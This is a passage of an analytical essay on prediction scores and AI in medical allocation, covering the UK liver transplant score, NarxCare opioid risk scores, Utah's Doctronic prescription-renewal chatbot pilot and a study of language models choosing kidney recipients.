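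The same difficulty applies to the early success. The UK introduced the score and national sharing of livers at the same time, with no comparison group, so the fall in deaths could have come from either. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing helped by sending livers to very ill patients in regions where livers had been scarce. The early results are good evidence that the two changes together worked at first, but they don't show whether predicting transplant benefit contributed.

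### From the 2015 warning to the 2025 review

A patient group had warned about the age effect in 2015, three years before the scheme began. "Younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives," it wrote in a response quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. The group pointed out that a five-year limit understates what younger people gain and that a death at a younger age costs more years of life. It also mentioned the effect of a long wait on a person's career and chances of having a family.

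The limit remained in place through the launch in 2018 and the update in 2022. The main outcomes chosen for the update's simulations may help explain why nobody acted. The statisticians listed deaths and removals by type of disease, the share of cancer patients at the top of the ranking, and total years of life. These would have shown whether the new version helped cancer patients, but none was broken down by age.

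A Financial Times investigation in November 2023, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise, made the problem widely known. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, discovered by accident that the score existed. She learned that doctors couldn't override it and that she had no right of appeal. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually worked out how age affected the score by using a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team.

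A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh results suggest that this is a slight overstatement, because younger patients with very severe disease could still reach the top. Doctors also had some discretion over the livers that go to individual centres. PSC Support's September 2025 statement, *NLOS*, calls these livers a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties.

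By then NHS Blood and Transplant was reviewing the scheme. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explained that the review would decide whether to keep the scheme as it was or change it, with recommendations going to the organisation's medical director and senior managers. PSC Support's statement responds to a draft of the report and describes its main proposals:

- The new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
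- It should rank patients by need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
- Patients should have a way to appeal against their priority.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.

Ranking by need would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the present score already depends mostly on how soon a patient is likely to die. Redefining need would be a larger change. According to PSC Support, the draft states that the risk of death doesn't capture need adequately. Some patients in the groups' joint response had stopped working or could barely walk, and one had planned suicide after two years of waiting. This suffering affects M1 only if it also makes death more likely. The draft also states that few validated measures of quality of life exist for this purpose, so the designers could end up with another weak proxy.

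The proposal on age could also harm older patients. If they die sooner than younger patients with the same blood results, a formula that ignores age will underestimate their risk, and more of them may die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues would rather collect better data, or limit how far the ages of recipients can depart from what society considers fair, than remove age altogether. The word "unadjusted" allows such a compromise.

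Manas (2025), the organisation's medical director, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December 2025 that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Rowe co-wrote the Edinburgh study and sat on the working group that planned the 2022 update. An NHS Blood and Transplant paper for the Liver Advisory Group shows that the organisation's statisticians were still helping to evaluate what needed to change.

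In late 2026, the scheme's official page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way to match livers to patients. PSC Support complains that the scheme went more than five years without making some changes that advisers had already agreed. But NHS Blood and Transplant can change an age rule under enough pressure. On December 2, 2026, it gave children much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

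### Better predictions and worse choices

*Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) shows that predicting survival more accurately can fail to fix a score like this, because the usual measure of accuracy is a poor guide to who will be ranked first.

That measure is the concordance index, or C-index, which is the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly predicts who will survive longer. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores about 0.5, and real models for heart transplants score around 0.6. Suppose there are 100 candidates for one heart, who would live for 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 months after the transplant. A model ranks them all correctly except the one who would live for a single month, whom it puts first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its C-index is 0.98. But anyone who followed its ranking would give the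 heart to the candidate who would live for only one month, while choosing a candidate at random would gain about 50 months on average.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove two general versions of this. For any C-index below 1, any deterministic rule that picks one patient from a model's predictions will, in some cases, achieve only an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible result. Adding randomness to the rule doesn't solve this, because even with a high C-index, no rule can guarantee a better expected result than picking a patient at random unless something more is known about the predictions.

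These are worst cases, so existing systems may still do better than a lottery. A model that makes ordinary mistakes throughout the ranking will usually put a fairly good candidate first. But the C-index can't rule out the worst case, and a hospital that uses it to choose between two models could pick the one that makes worse decisions.

The paper's alternative comes from research on search engines, where the first few results matter most. If *T*₁ is the true survival of the patient a model ranks first, *T*₂ that of the second, and so on, the model's score for its top *k* patients is

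*T*₁/log₂(2) + *T*₂/log₂(3) + … + *T*ₖ/log₂(*k* + 1).

Dividing this by the score of a perfect ranking gives the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. With *k* = 1, NDCG is the survival of the model's first choice divided by that of the best candidate. The model in the example gets 1/100, or 0.01, which makes the mistake obvious.

This measure does come with a guarantee. Suppose a model's NDCG is *α*, and a rule picks one of its top *k* patients at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights 1/log₂(2), 1/log₂(3) and so on. The expected survival is then the model's score divided by the sum of the weights. A perfect ranking scores at least as much as its best candidate's survival, so the rule achieves at least

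*α* / (sum of the weights)

of the best possible result. For *k* = 5 the weights add up to about 2.95, so the guarantee is roughly *α*/3. For *k* = 1 it is *α* itself, which is little more than the definition of the measure. A larger *k* weakens the promise, but it may make the measurement less dependent on a single patient.

Nobody knows the total survival time of patients who are still alive or whom doctors have lost track of. The researchers propose either filling in the missing time with a survival model's estimate, or leaving those patients out and giving more weight to similar patients whose survival time is known. Under the second method, a death after six years that had only a 50% chance of appearing in the records counts as twelve years, to make up for deaths that went unrecorded. Both methods give the right answer on average if the models behind them are correct. The researchers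 then use existing survival models to help train new ones that focus on the top of the ranking.

On historical data from US heart transplants, this raised the NDCG of standard models by 50% to 100% and roughly doubled it for the first choice. Zilberstein and colleagues estimate that the doubling would add nearly 50,000 years of life annually in the US. That figure assumes 4,000 transplants a year and a median of 12 years before a transplanted heart fails, which multiply to 48,000. This implies that the average transplanted heart would last twice as long if doctors chose recipients better.

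This is hard to believe. A model can double the survival of its first choice from a large group, but the patient who receives the first heart isn't available for the second. With thousands of hearts to give out each year, most must go to patients who aren't near the top of any ranking. The improvement in NDCG is a good reason to simulate the method with hearts and patients arriving over time, which would give a much better estimate of the years gained.

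The criticism applies only partly to the UK liver score. Allen and colleagues chose the score by simulating who would receive each liver and comparing the resulting deaths and years of life, so they tested allocation as well as prediction. However, the simulations for the 2022 update calculated years of life from expected survival, and a model that overestimated how long some patients could wait might also have hidden the harm of making them wait. The heart experiments predict how long a transplanted heart will last but don't subtract how long the patient would have lived without it.

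## Opioid risk scores in US pharmacies

Many American doctors and pharmacists see an opioid risk score from NarxCare, a product of the company Bamboo Health. The score measures how closely a patient's prescription record resembles the records of people who died of an accidental overdose. The person looking at it has to decide whether the patient would be better off with or without the drug. The score does not compare those two outcomes, unlike the UK liver score, which compares how long a patient is likely to live with and without a transplant.

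### From state records to a three-digit score

US states keep databases, called prescription drug monitoring programs, of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, including opioids, sedatives and stimulants. Doctors and pharmacists use them to check what a patient has already received. Bamboo Health's NarxCare turns the entries into charts and scores, which can appear in a patient's medical record or in a pharmacy's software. According to the company's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use it. McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, put the number at 44 of the country's 54 programs. The figures may differ because Bamboo Health also runs the databases of states that don't use NarxCare.

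Each patient gets a Narx Score from 000 to 999 for each of the three types of drug. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual v2.0* (2024) describes how the opioid score is calculated from doses, the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies, and the days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped. The software counts these over four periods, ranging from two months to two years, and converts the counts to a scale of 0 to 99 by comparing the patient with others in the state. The first two digits of the score are a weighted average of these values, with doses making up half the weight. The last digit is the number of active opioid prescriptions, so a patient with an average of 63 and two active prescriptions scores 632.

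A separate Overdose Risk Score uses the same range. Its developers used logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the results to estimate the odds of an outcome. They compared more than 5,000 people who died of an accidental overdose in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016 with about 500,000 patients who took controlled drugs and didn't. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) lists nine inputs for the original version, all of them doses or numbers of prescriptions, prescribers and pharmacies. The newer version has ten, and four of them carry three-quarters of the weight:

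- past use of medication for opioid addiction (30%)
- the number of "high-risk" prescriptions in the past year, such as fentanyl patches (19%)
- being male (16%)
- the number of pharmacies used in the past year (10%)

In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old man with only one controlled-drug prescription, for testosterone, scores 320 because of his age and sex.

Bamboo Health publishes the inputs and their approximate weights, but not the full formula, the training data or its method of matching death records to prescriptions. Outsiders therefore can't resolve apparent contradictions in the documents. For example, the manual says the developers matched living patients to dead ones by sex. Both groups would then have the same share of men, so the model couldn't learn from them how risk differs by sex. Yet the manual attributes the weight on being male partly to the training data.

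Bamboo Health's statements about NarxCare's data have also changed. The *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) listed insurance claims, health records and criminal justice data among the possible sources for its risk scores. The company now says that no part of NarxCare has ever contained such data. Both statements could be true if the company advertised an option that no state took up.

### Risk with and without the prescription

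A pharmacist who wants to prevent overdoses needs to compare two futures for the same patient:

P(death if dispensed) − P(death if refused).

The Overdose Risk Score can't provide this difference because it estimates risk rather than benefit. Confusing risk with benefit is more dangerous in pharmacies than in care management, because a high score may lead a pharmacist to withhold treatment instead of offering more help.

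A hypothetical patient has taken the same opioid dose for ten years after a spinal injury. Her risk of a fatal overdose in the next year is 1% if she keeps getting the drug and 2% if her supply stops, because she may go into withdrawal and buy pills on the street. Another patient has a sprained ankle and has never taken an opioid. His risk is 0.02% with the prescription and 0.01% without it. Any accurate risk score would rank her far above him, even though refusing the prescription would double her risk and slightly reduce his.

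The numbers are invented, but the worry is common among pain specialists. In *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, Lynn Webster told Pain News Network that doctors could increase the risk of overdose if they respond to an overestimated NarxCare score by forcing a patient onto a lower dose or abandoning the patient.

The problem is clearest in the newer score's largest input, which is the use of a medicine such as buprenorphine for opioid addiction. Someone who takes such a medicine has been addicted, so the input may well predict overdose. But the medicine treats the addiction, and the study that the manual cites to support this input is about overdoses after patients stopped taking buprenorphine. A pharmacist who refused the next refill because of the score would put the patient in that position.

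A patient who gave up treatment could eventually get a better score because, according to the manual, the input that contributes most to it covers the most recent year. Narx Scores also fall as prescriptions get older, and state databases don't record heroin or illicit fentanyl, so a patient who switched from a pharmacy to a dealer would look safer over time.

Sometimes a factor that raises a patient's overdose risk also makes an opioid prescription more dangerous. Opioids and sedatives can both slow breathing, so a recent sedative prescription is a good reason to hesitate before adding an opioid. NarxCare sensibly gives patients who take only sedatives a small opioid score, which is meant to alert the doctor to the danger of combining the two. A high risk can also be a reason to offer more help, such as naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

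### Why a patient might use several doctors and pharmacies

Counting prescribers is a reasonable way to look for people who collect opioids from many doctors to misuse or sell them, but it also picks out patients who have other reasons for seeing several doctors. Bamboo Health describes a man with back pain who saw 17 prescribers in a year, and notes that such a patient may attend a clinic with changing staff or rely on emergency departments because he can't get regular care. A cancer patient may get opioids from a surgeon and an oncologist, and someone in a remote area may have to try several pharmacies to find the drug in stock. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, argues that scores built on such data worsen discrimination by race, sex, income and health.

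The manual's example tables allow an estimate of how much using more prescribers and pharmacies raises a Narx Score. For example, one patient might have a single doctor and a single pharmacy, while another on the same drugs and doses has used two prescribers and two pharmacies in the past two months, four prescribers and three pharmacies in six months, five and four in a year, and six and four in two years. The second patient would score about 60 points higher, even if no prescriptions overlapped. That is a moderate difference on a scale where 78% of patients score 200 or less. The newer Overdose Risk Score still counts pharmacies but no longer counts prescribers.

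The main study in NarxCare's favour also found a link with illness. *Validation and threshold identification of a prescription drug monitoring program* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compared the opioid Narx Score with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. The participants were 1,523 people picking up opioids at 19 Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, according to Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022).

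The Narx Score and the questionnaire agreed on whether a patient was at low risk in about 69% of cases. Another 17.2% of patients were false positives, with a raised Narx Score but a low risk on the questionnaire, and they more often reported disability, poor health and severe pain. The remaining 13.4% had a low Narx Score but a raised risk on the questionnaire, and they reported more past overdoses and drug use.

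Cochran and colleagues concluded that the score could be a useful first screen because it takes no extra time and is widely available. They put its accuracy at 86.5%, but they counted false positives as successes, reasoning that those patients may need help with untreated pain. This is fair if pharmacists respond to the score by asking about pain, but if they refuse the prescription, the same patients may lose what relief they have.

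### What a precision of 75% means

*Precision* is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted outcome. The 2023 overview gives the original Overdose Risk Score a precision of 75%, which sounds as if three out of four flagged patients will die of an overdose. It also reports a *recall* of 57%, the share of deaths that the score caught, and a *specificity* of 81%, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. If *p* is the share of patients who die, then

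precision = recall × *p* / [recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

The company's three figures fit this formula only if *p* is one half, so its test must have given equal weight to people who died and people who didn't. The next table applies the same recall and specificity to 10,000 patients at lower death rates.

| Share who die | Deaths | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Precision |
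|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 2,850 | 950 | 75% |
| 1 in 9 | 1,111 | 633 | 1,689 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 57 | 1,881 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5.7 | 1,898 | 0.3% |

The score performs equally well in every row, but as deaths become rarer, the survivors it wrongly flags come to outnumber the deaths it catches. The US had 106,699 drug overdose deaths in 2021, or about one for every 3,000 people. Patients with controlled prescriptions probably face a higher risk than average, but even at 1 in 1,000 the score would flag more than 300 survivors for each death it caught. That ratio might be acceptable if a flag led to an offer of naloxone, which does little harm to someone who never needs it, but it is far too high to justify refusing treatment.

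The original score also did much worse when Bamboo Health tested it on about 400 deaths in a second state between 2017 and 2023. It flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who didn't, which is barely better than chance. The company points out that illicit drugs were causing many more of the deaths by then, and that more patients were taking addiction medication, which raised their scores.

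The newer version did better overall in the second state, but high scores lost most of their value for predicting overdose death. The table shows the odds of an overdose death relative to patients scoring below 200.

| Newer score | Odds in the original state | Odds in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 200–299 | 5.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 300–399 | 14.3 times | 3.8 times |
| 400–499 | 64.3 times | 4.7 times |
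| 500 and over | 182 to 841 times | 4.8 times |

In the second state, a patient who scored 250 had nearly the same odds of dying as one who scored over 500. The company's own counts are also hard to reconcile with its headline figures for this test, a recall of 75% and a specificity of 73%. A cut-off of 300 would catch 75% of the deaths, but about 64% of survivors also scored 300 or more, so the specificity would be 36%. A higher cut-off could produce the published figures only if almost all the patients who died with scores between 300 and 399 were near the top of that range.

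### An attempt to rebuild the score

Wang, Stofer and colleagues tried to reconstruct the original Overdose Risk Score from the company's 2023 description (*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, npj Digital Medicine, February 2026). They used California's prescription database for 2010–2023, with more than 33 million observations, and insurance claims for 2006–2022, with about 1.6 million. From these they calculated doses and the numbers of prescribers, high-dose prescriptions and, in California, pharmacies. They trained models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, and tried adding information such as age, sex and neighbourhood income. The models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the company's 0.75.

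The difference in base rates is enough to explain most of the gap, though the paper suggests that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps, or that information about the outcome leaked into its training data. About 1% of the Californian patients and about 11% of the insured patients had the outcome that the models were predicting. As the table of precision shows, the company's own recall and specificity would give a precision of 0.03 and 0.27 respectively at those rates, so the original score would have been in the same range as the reconstructions.

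The reconstruction also predicted different outcomes from the original. In the California data, the models predicted who would receive medication for opioid addiction, which leaves out people who never get treatment and many who get methadone from specialist clinics. In the insurance data, they predicted any recorded harm related to opioids. The researchers' list of inputs doesn't include sedative doses, which accounted for two of the original nine inputs. Bamboo Health had also released its newer version by the time the paper appeared. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited and say they are not claiming that NarxCare's results are wrong.

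So the study is weak evidence about whether the company's model is better or worse than advertised, but better evidence about how well these records can predict the outcome. Even with neighbourhood information and more flexible models, most of the patients flagged didn't have the outcome. Bamboo Health could show how well its own score works by running it on every patient in a state's database and publishing how many of those flagged later died.

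### Epic's separate score

Epic, which makes widely used electronic health record software, has its own score for the risk of opioid addiction or overdose. In *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested the score on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems, none of whom had been diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction) at the start. Over the next 12 months, 2,362 of them overdosed or received that diagnosis. The score had flagged 185 of these patients, or 7.8%. It had also flagged about 2,480 patients who had neither outcome, so its precision was 6.9%.

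The score was good at ranking patients. It ranked a patient who had an overdose or diagnosis above one who didn't 81.5% of the time. But only 0.4% of patients scored high enough to count as high risk, so the score missed most of the people it was meant to find. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms.

A flagged patient was still about 20 times as likely as the average patient to have one of these outcomes. Hooker and colleagues write that clinics may adopt such tools to find people who need treatment for addiction. A twentyfold risk is a good reason to talk to a patient about addiction but a poor reason to refuse pain relief, since 93% of flagged patients had neither outcome within the year. A low score isn't very reassuring either, and low-scoring patients with undiagnosed addiction count as correct predictions unless they overdosed.

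### What clinicians do with the number

Bamboo Health says that nobody should give or withhold a drug solely because of its scores, and that the Overdose Risk Score "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose, but only highlights similarities to people who have. Its earlier descriptions were less cautious. In the 2023 overview, it called the original score an indicator of the likelihood of an overdose death. In *About NarxCare*, an information sheet issued under its former name, Appriss Health, it told patients in Florida that the number corresponds to their risk of overdose. McElfresh and colleagues found a similar conflict between marketing materials, which described the score as a way to raise awareness, and user guides, which recommended particular actions for particular scores.

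Doctors may find the disclaimer hard to follow in practice. *Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), an ethnography based on interviews with clinicians and observation in clinics, found that a patient's score can affect the doctor's own reputation and career, and that the single number mixes the patient's risk of overdose with the doctor's legal liability and the harm to society. Some clinicians refuse to use the scores, some anticipate them, and others adapt them to their own practice, but none can avoid them entirely. A doctor under this pressure has a reason to refuse a prescription even when the patient would benefit. Interviews and observation can't establish how often that happens.

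A news report in the AI Incident Database describes Bobby Mukkamala, a Michigan surgeon who saw an elevated score when he was about to prescribe opioids after an operation. He said opioids are difficult to avoid because surgery on the nose and face is very painful. The score's inputs do not include the pain an operation causes.

The US veterans' health service uses its own tool, STORM, which estimates the risk of overdose or suicide. Staff are supposed to review the patients at highest risk, and the screen shows possible ways to make their treatment safer. McElfresh and colleagues, several of whom work for the veterans' department, report that researchers used randomised designs to measure how this process affected patients. NarxCare, by contrast, had had no clinical evaluation by 2023. *CTN-0138* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for a group-randomised trial of a pharmacy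 tool based on prescription databases.

### Who gets refused

None of these studies measures how NarxCare changes dispensing by race, sex, income or illness. Wang and colleagues mention a growing number of reports that patients, especially in marginalised communities, have been denied pain treatment because of their scores. These reports are reason to investigate refusals, but they do not establish how common refusals are or whether the same pharmacists would have refused without a score.

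The newer Overdose Risk Score gives a man more points than a woman with the same prescriptions, and the pharmacy study found that patients with disabilities and severe pain were more likely to be false positives on the Narx Score. The case about income and insurance is supported only by argument. People without a regular doctor plausibly see more prescribers, but nobody in this research has compared their scores or refusals with those of better-insured patients who are equally ill.

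It is unclear even whether the scores help or harm Black patients. Bamboo Health says that its analytics don't include race, ethnicity, insurance status or payment method, but other inputs can carry some of the same information, as past bills did in the care management score. According to *Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference, Pain Treatment Satisfaction*, Black patients are less likely than similar White patients to receive opioids for pain. Fewer prescriptions would tend to lower their scores, which could lead to fewer refusals. Lower scores could also cause pharmacists to overlook Black patients who are in danger, a concern because Black people now die of overdoses at a higher rate than White people.

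*Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Postpartum Opioid Prescribing Practices* found no significant change in opioid prescribing after low-risk pregnancies when states introduced prescription monitoring databases. One would expect the databases to affect these patients least, and the study did not test risk scores. Researchers could make the same before-and-after comparison in states that added NarxCare to an existing database if they could link prescriptions to records of patients' race, income and diagnoses.

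## Language models that renew prescriptions or choose between patients

A pharmacist who sees a high opioid risk score still decides whether to dispense the drug. In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic has been making the first decision on prescription renewals since January 2026, and the company behind it wants most renewals to go through without a doctor's approval. Doctronic works from clinical guidelines and a list of permitted drugs. Researchers have also asked general-purpose language models, given no allocation rule, to choose between patients, to see what priorities the models have picked up in training.

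### How Utah's chatbot renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms for Doctronic. The state agrees not to penalise the company for letting software authorise prescription renewals, normally a job for licensed professionals. The waiver lasts 12 months from signing, and the office can extend it once, by up to a year.

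A patient creates a free account, proves their identity through an outside service, and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise the chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug such as an opioid.

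The list covers about 190 common drugs, including statins, antidepressants and birth control pills. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds. The same memorandum notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, and both are on the list. The original list also included flecainide, one of the two drugs that raised the death rate in the heartbeat trial. In May the office proposed removing it, and by July a drug for irregular heartbeats was off the list, according to the Associated Press story by Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

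Under the agreement, doctors check less as the pilot grows.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article also describes phase two as a check of only 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the agreement requires.

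### The medical board asks for a halt

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter dated April 20 (Perrone dates it to March) asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a new drug interaction, and that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on poor treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

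The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every refill. That is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address phase three, when no doctor would see most renewals. The officials also pointed out that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

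In its May memorandum, the office goes further to meet the board's concerns, proposing that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. It also asks Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service saying the company can't be liable for malpractice. But the office defends the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice, in which a covering doctor may approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review. If that is the alternative, a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement.

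Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Perrone that the company's goal is to "meet patients where they need healthcare". Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in a letter to press for strong safeguards.

Since then the state has set up a working group with the board and begun an independent review of the results. It also has a healthcare AI advisory group, whose members include the head of the state's rural health association and Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who has criticised the pilot's contract. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Utah approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce,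 2026) reports that by October Nolla and August AI also had pilots, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on to the programme.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, has largely stayed out of the dispute. It told Perrone in July that it hadn't authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives regard their product as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. It received hundreds (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's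 job.

### What agreement with doctors measures

In May the state released results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, and the table shows them as cases per 1,000 requests.

| Chatbot's decision | Reviewing doctor's opinion | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal is appropriate | 655 |
| Renew | More information needed | 65 |
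| Refer to a doctor | Referral is appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral is overly cautious | 87 |

Doctors therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare also reports that either the first doctor or a second one found 97% of the renewals appropriate. The higher figure is too generous, because the second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had wanted more information, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

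Even the 91% is a proxy for safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about a symptom, the doctor reading the record might not consider it.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team had found weaknesses that people could exploit by deliberately misusing the system, but the office judged the risk to typical users to be low. This is somewhat reassuring, but 250 patients are too few to rule out rare harms. If the pilot seriously harmed 1.2% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such case among 250.

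Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many of the referrals overly cautious. The office agrees that less caution could eventually improve access, though it is in no hurry. But a more lenient system would probably also renew some prescriptions it was right to refer. Somebody has to decide how many unsafe renewals are acceptable for each patient spared a needless delay. The agreement lists the approval rate and how often doctors concur with the system as benchmarks, but it sets no target for either and no rule for trading one off against the other.

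### Who gains access

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, lists the pilot's goals as less work for doctors, fewer gaps in treatment and wider access to care, particularly in rural areas with few doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* also lists lower costs as a goal.

The benchmarks for all three phases cover approvals, agreement with doctors, successful transmission to pharmacies, requests for a human doctor, customer satisfaction and speed. None of them measures whether a patient would otherwise have gone without the drug. Suppose Doctronic renews 100 prescriptions, and 95 of those patients would have got the same renewal from their usual doctor the next day. The pilot has then prevented a gap in treatment for at most five people, but its approval rate and speed would be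 the same if it had prevented one for all 100.

None of the benchmarks compares groups of patients either. According to its status page, the office put safety data first and plans to collect economic and public health outcomes later, including effects on specific patient populations. The office acknowledges that there is no robust evidence of benefit yet. It has only anecdotes, such as praise for the chatbot's round-the-clock availability and support for several languages.

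Better data on users would still leave out everyone who never tries the service. The office acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody knows how users differ from other patients. Most users might have a regular doctor and like the convenience, or they might have no doctor. The published results would fit either case. A patient whose photo the software can't read gets an email address for technical support, and it is unclear whether any benchmark includes that patient. Nobody has shown that the pilot excludes or harms a particular group, but the published figures couldn't show whether it does.

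The office has already had to make one decision that affects who benefits from the pilot. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record, or arrange a video visit, before renewing any prescription. According to the memorandum, this rule would shut out many of the people the pilot is most likely to help, since an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and write down the reason when they decline.

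That is a reasonable compromise, but it carries a risk for the same people. Patients with no regular doctor may gain the most from easy renewals, but they are also less likely to have anyone else who would notice that a drug had become unsuitable. The recorded reasons could at least help show how many users have no doctor, which would be the first direct evidence about who gains access.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

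Doctronic never has to rank patients because one patient's renewal takes nothing away from another's, but a donated kidney can go to only one person. The UK ranks liver patients with a formula that outsiders can examine. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, no formula and asked them which of two patients should get the kidney. All nine are now well behind the best available models, which may answer differently.

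In the first experiment, patients varied in age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependent relatives. In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in only one of these respects, and the other five pairs required a trade-off. The researchers gave each model all 14 pairs 60 times and compared its answers with those of people who had seen the same pairs in an earlier study.

The models mostly agreed with people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they differed over dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models agreed with people when only the number of dependents differed, but not when age and drinking differed too. These models apparently gave family ties some weight, but not the same weight as people did. Models and people also combined the same facts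 differently in a second set of scenarios, which added the patient's general health.

The models were also much more consistent than people. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority for that pair, while the models departed from their own usual choice 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. If 83% of doctors would choose one kind of patient over another, and 100 doctors each allocated one kidney, about 17 kidneys would go to the less favoured kind. A model that always gave the majority's answer would give those patients none, much as a tiny advantage per course sent every course to district A.

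Consistency has advantages, since a patient's chances shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models because it contrasts many people's answers with one model's repeated answers, and one person asked 60 times might be just as consistent.

The experiment on ties is more worrying. When the researchers added an option such as flipping a coin, people chose it far more often than the models did. A coin flip gives both patients a chance and shows a doctor that the case is close. A firm recommendation does neither, so a doctor might defer to a model on the cases where people disagree most.

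Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned models on a small number of human decisions, adjusting only a small set of extra parameters. The models' choices moved closer to people's, and the models declared more ties, but they still didn't match people's sense of when a case was too close to call.

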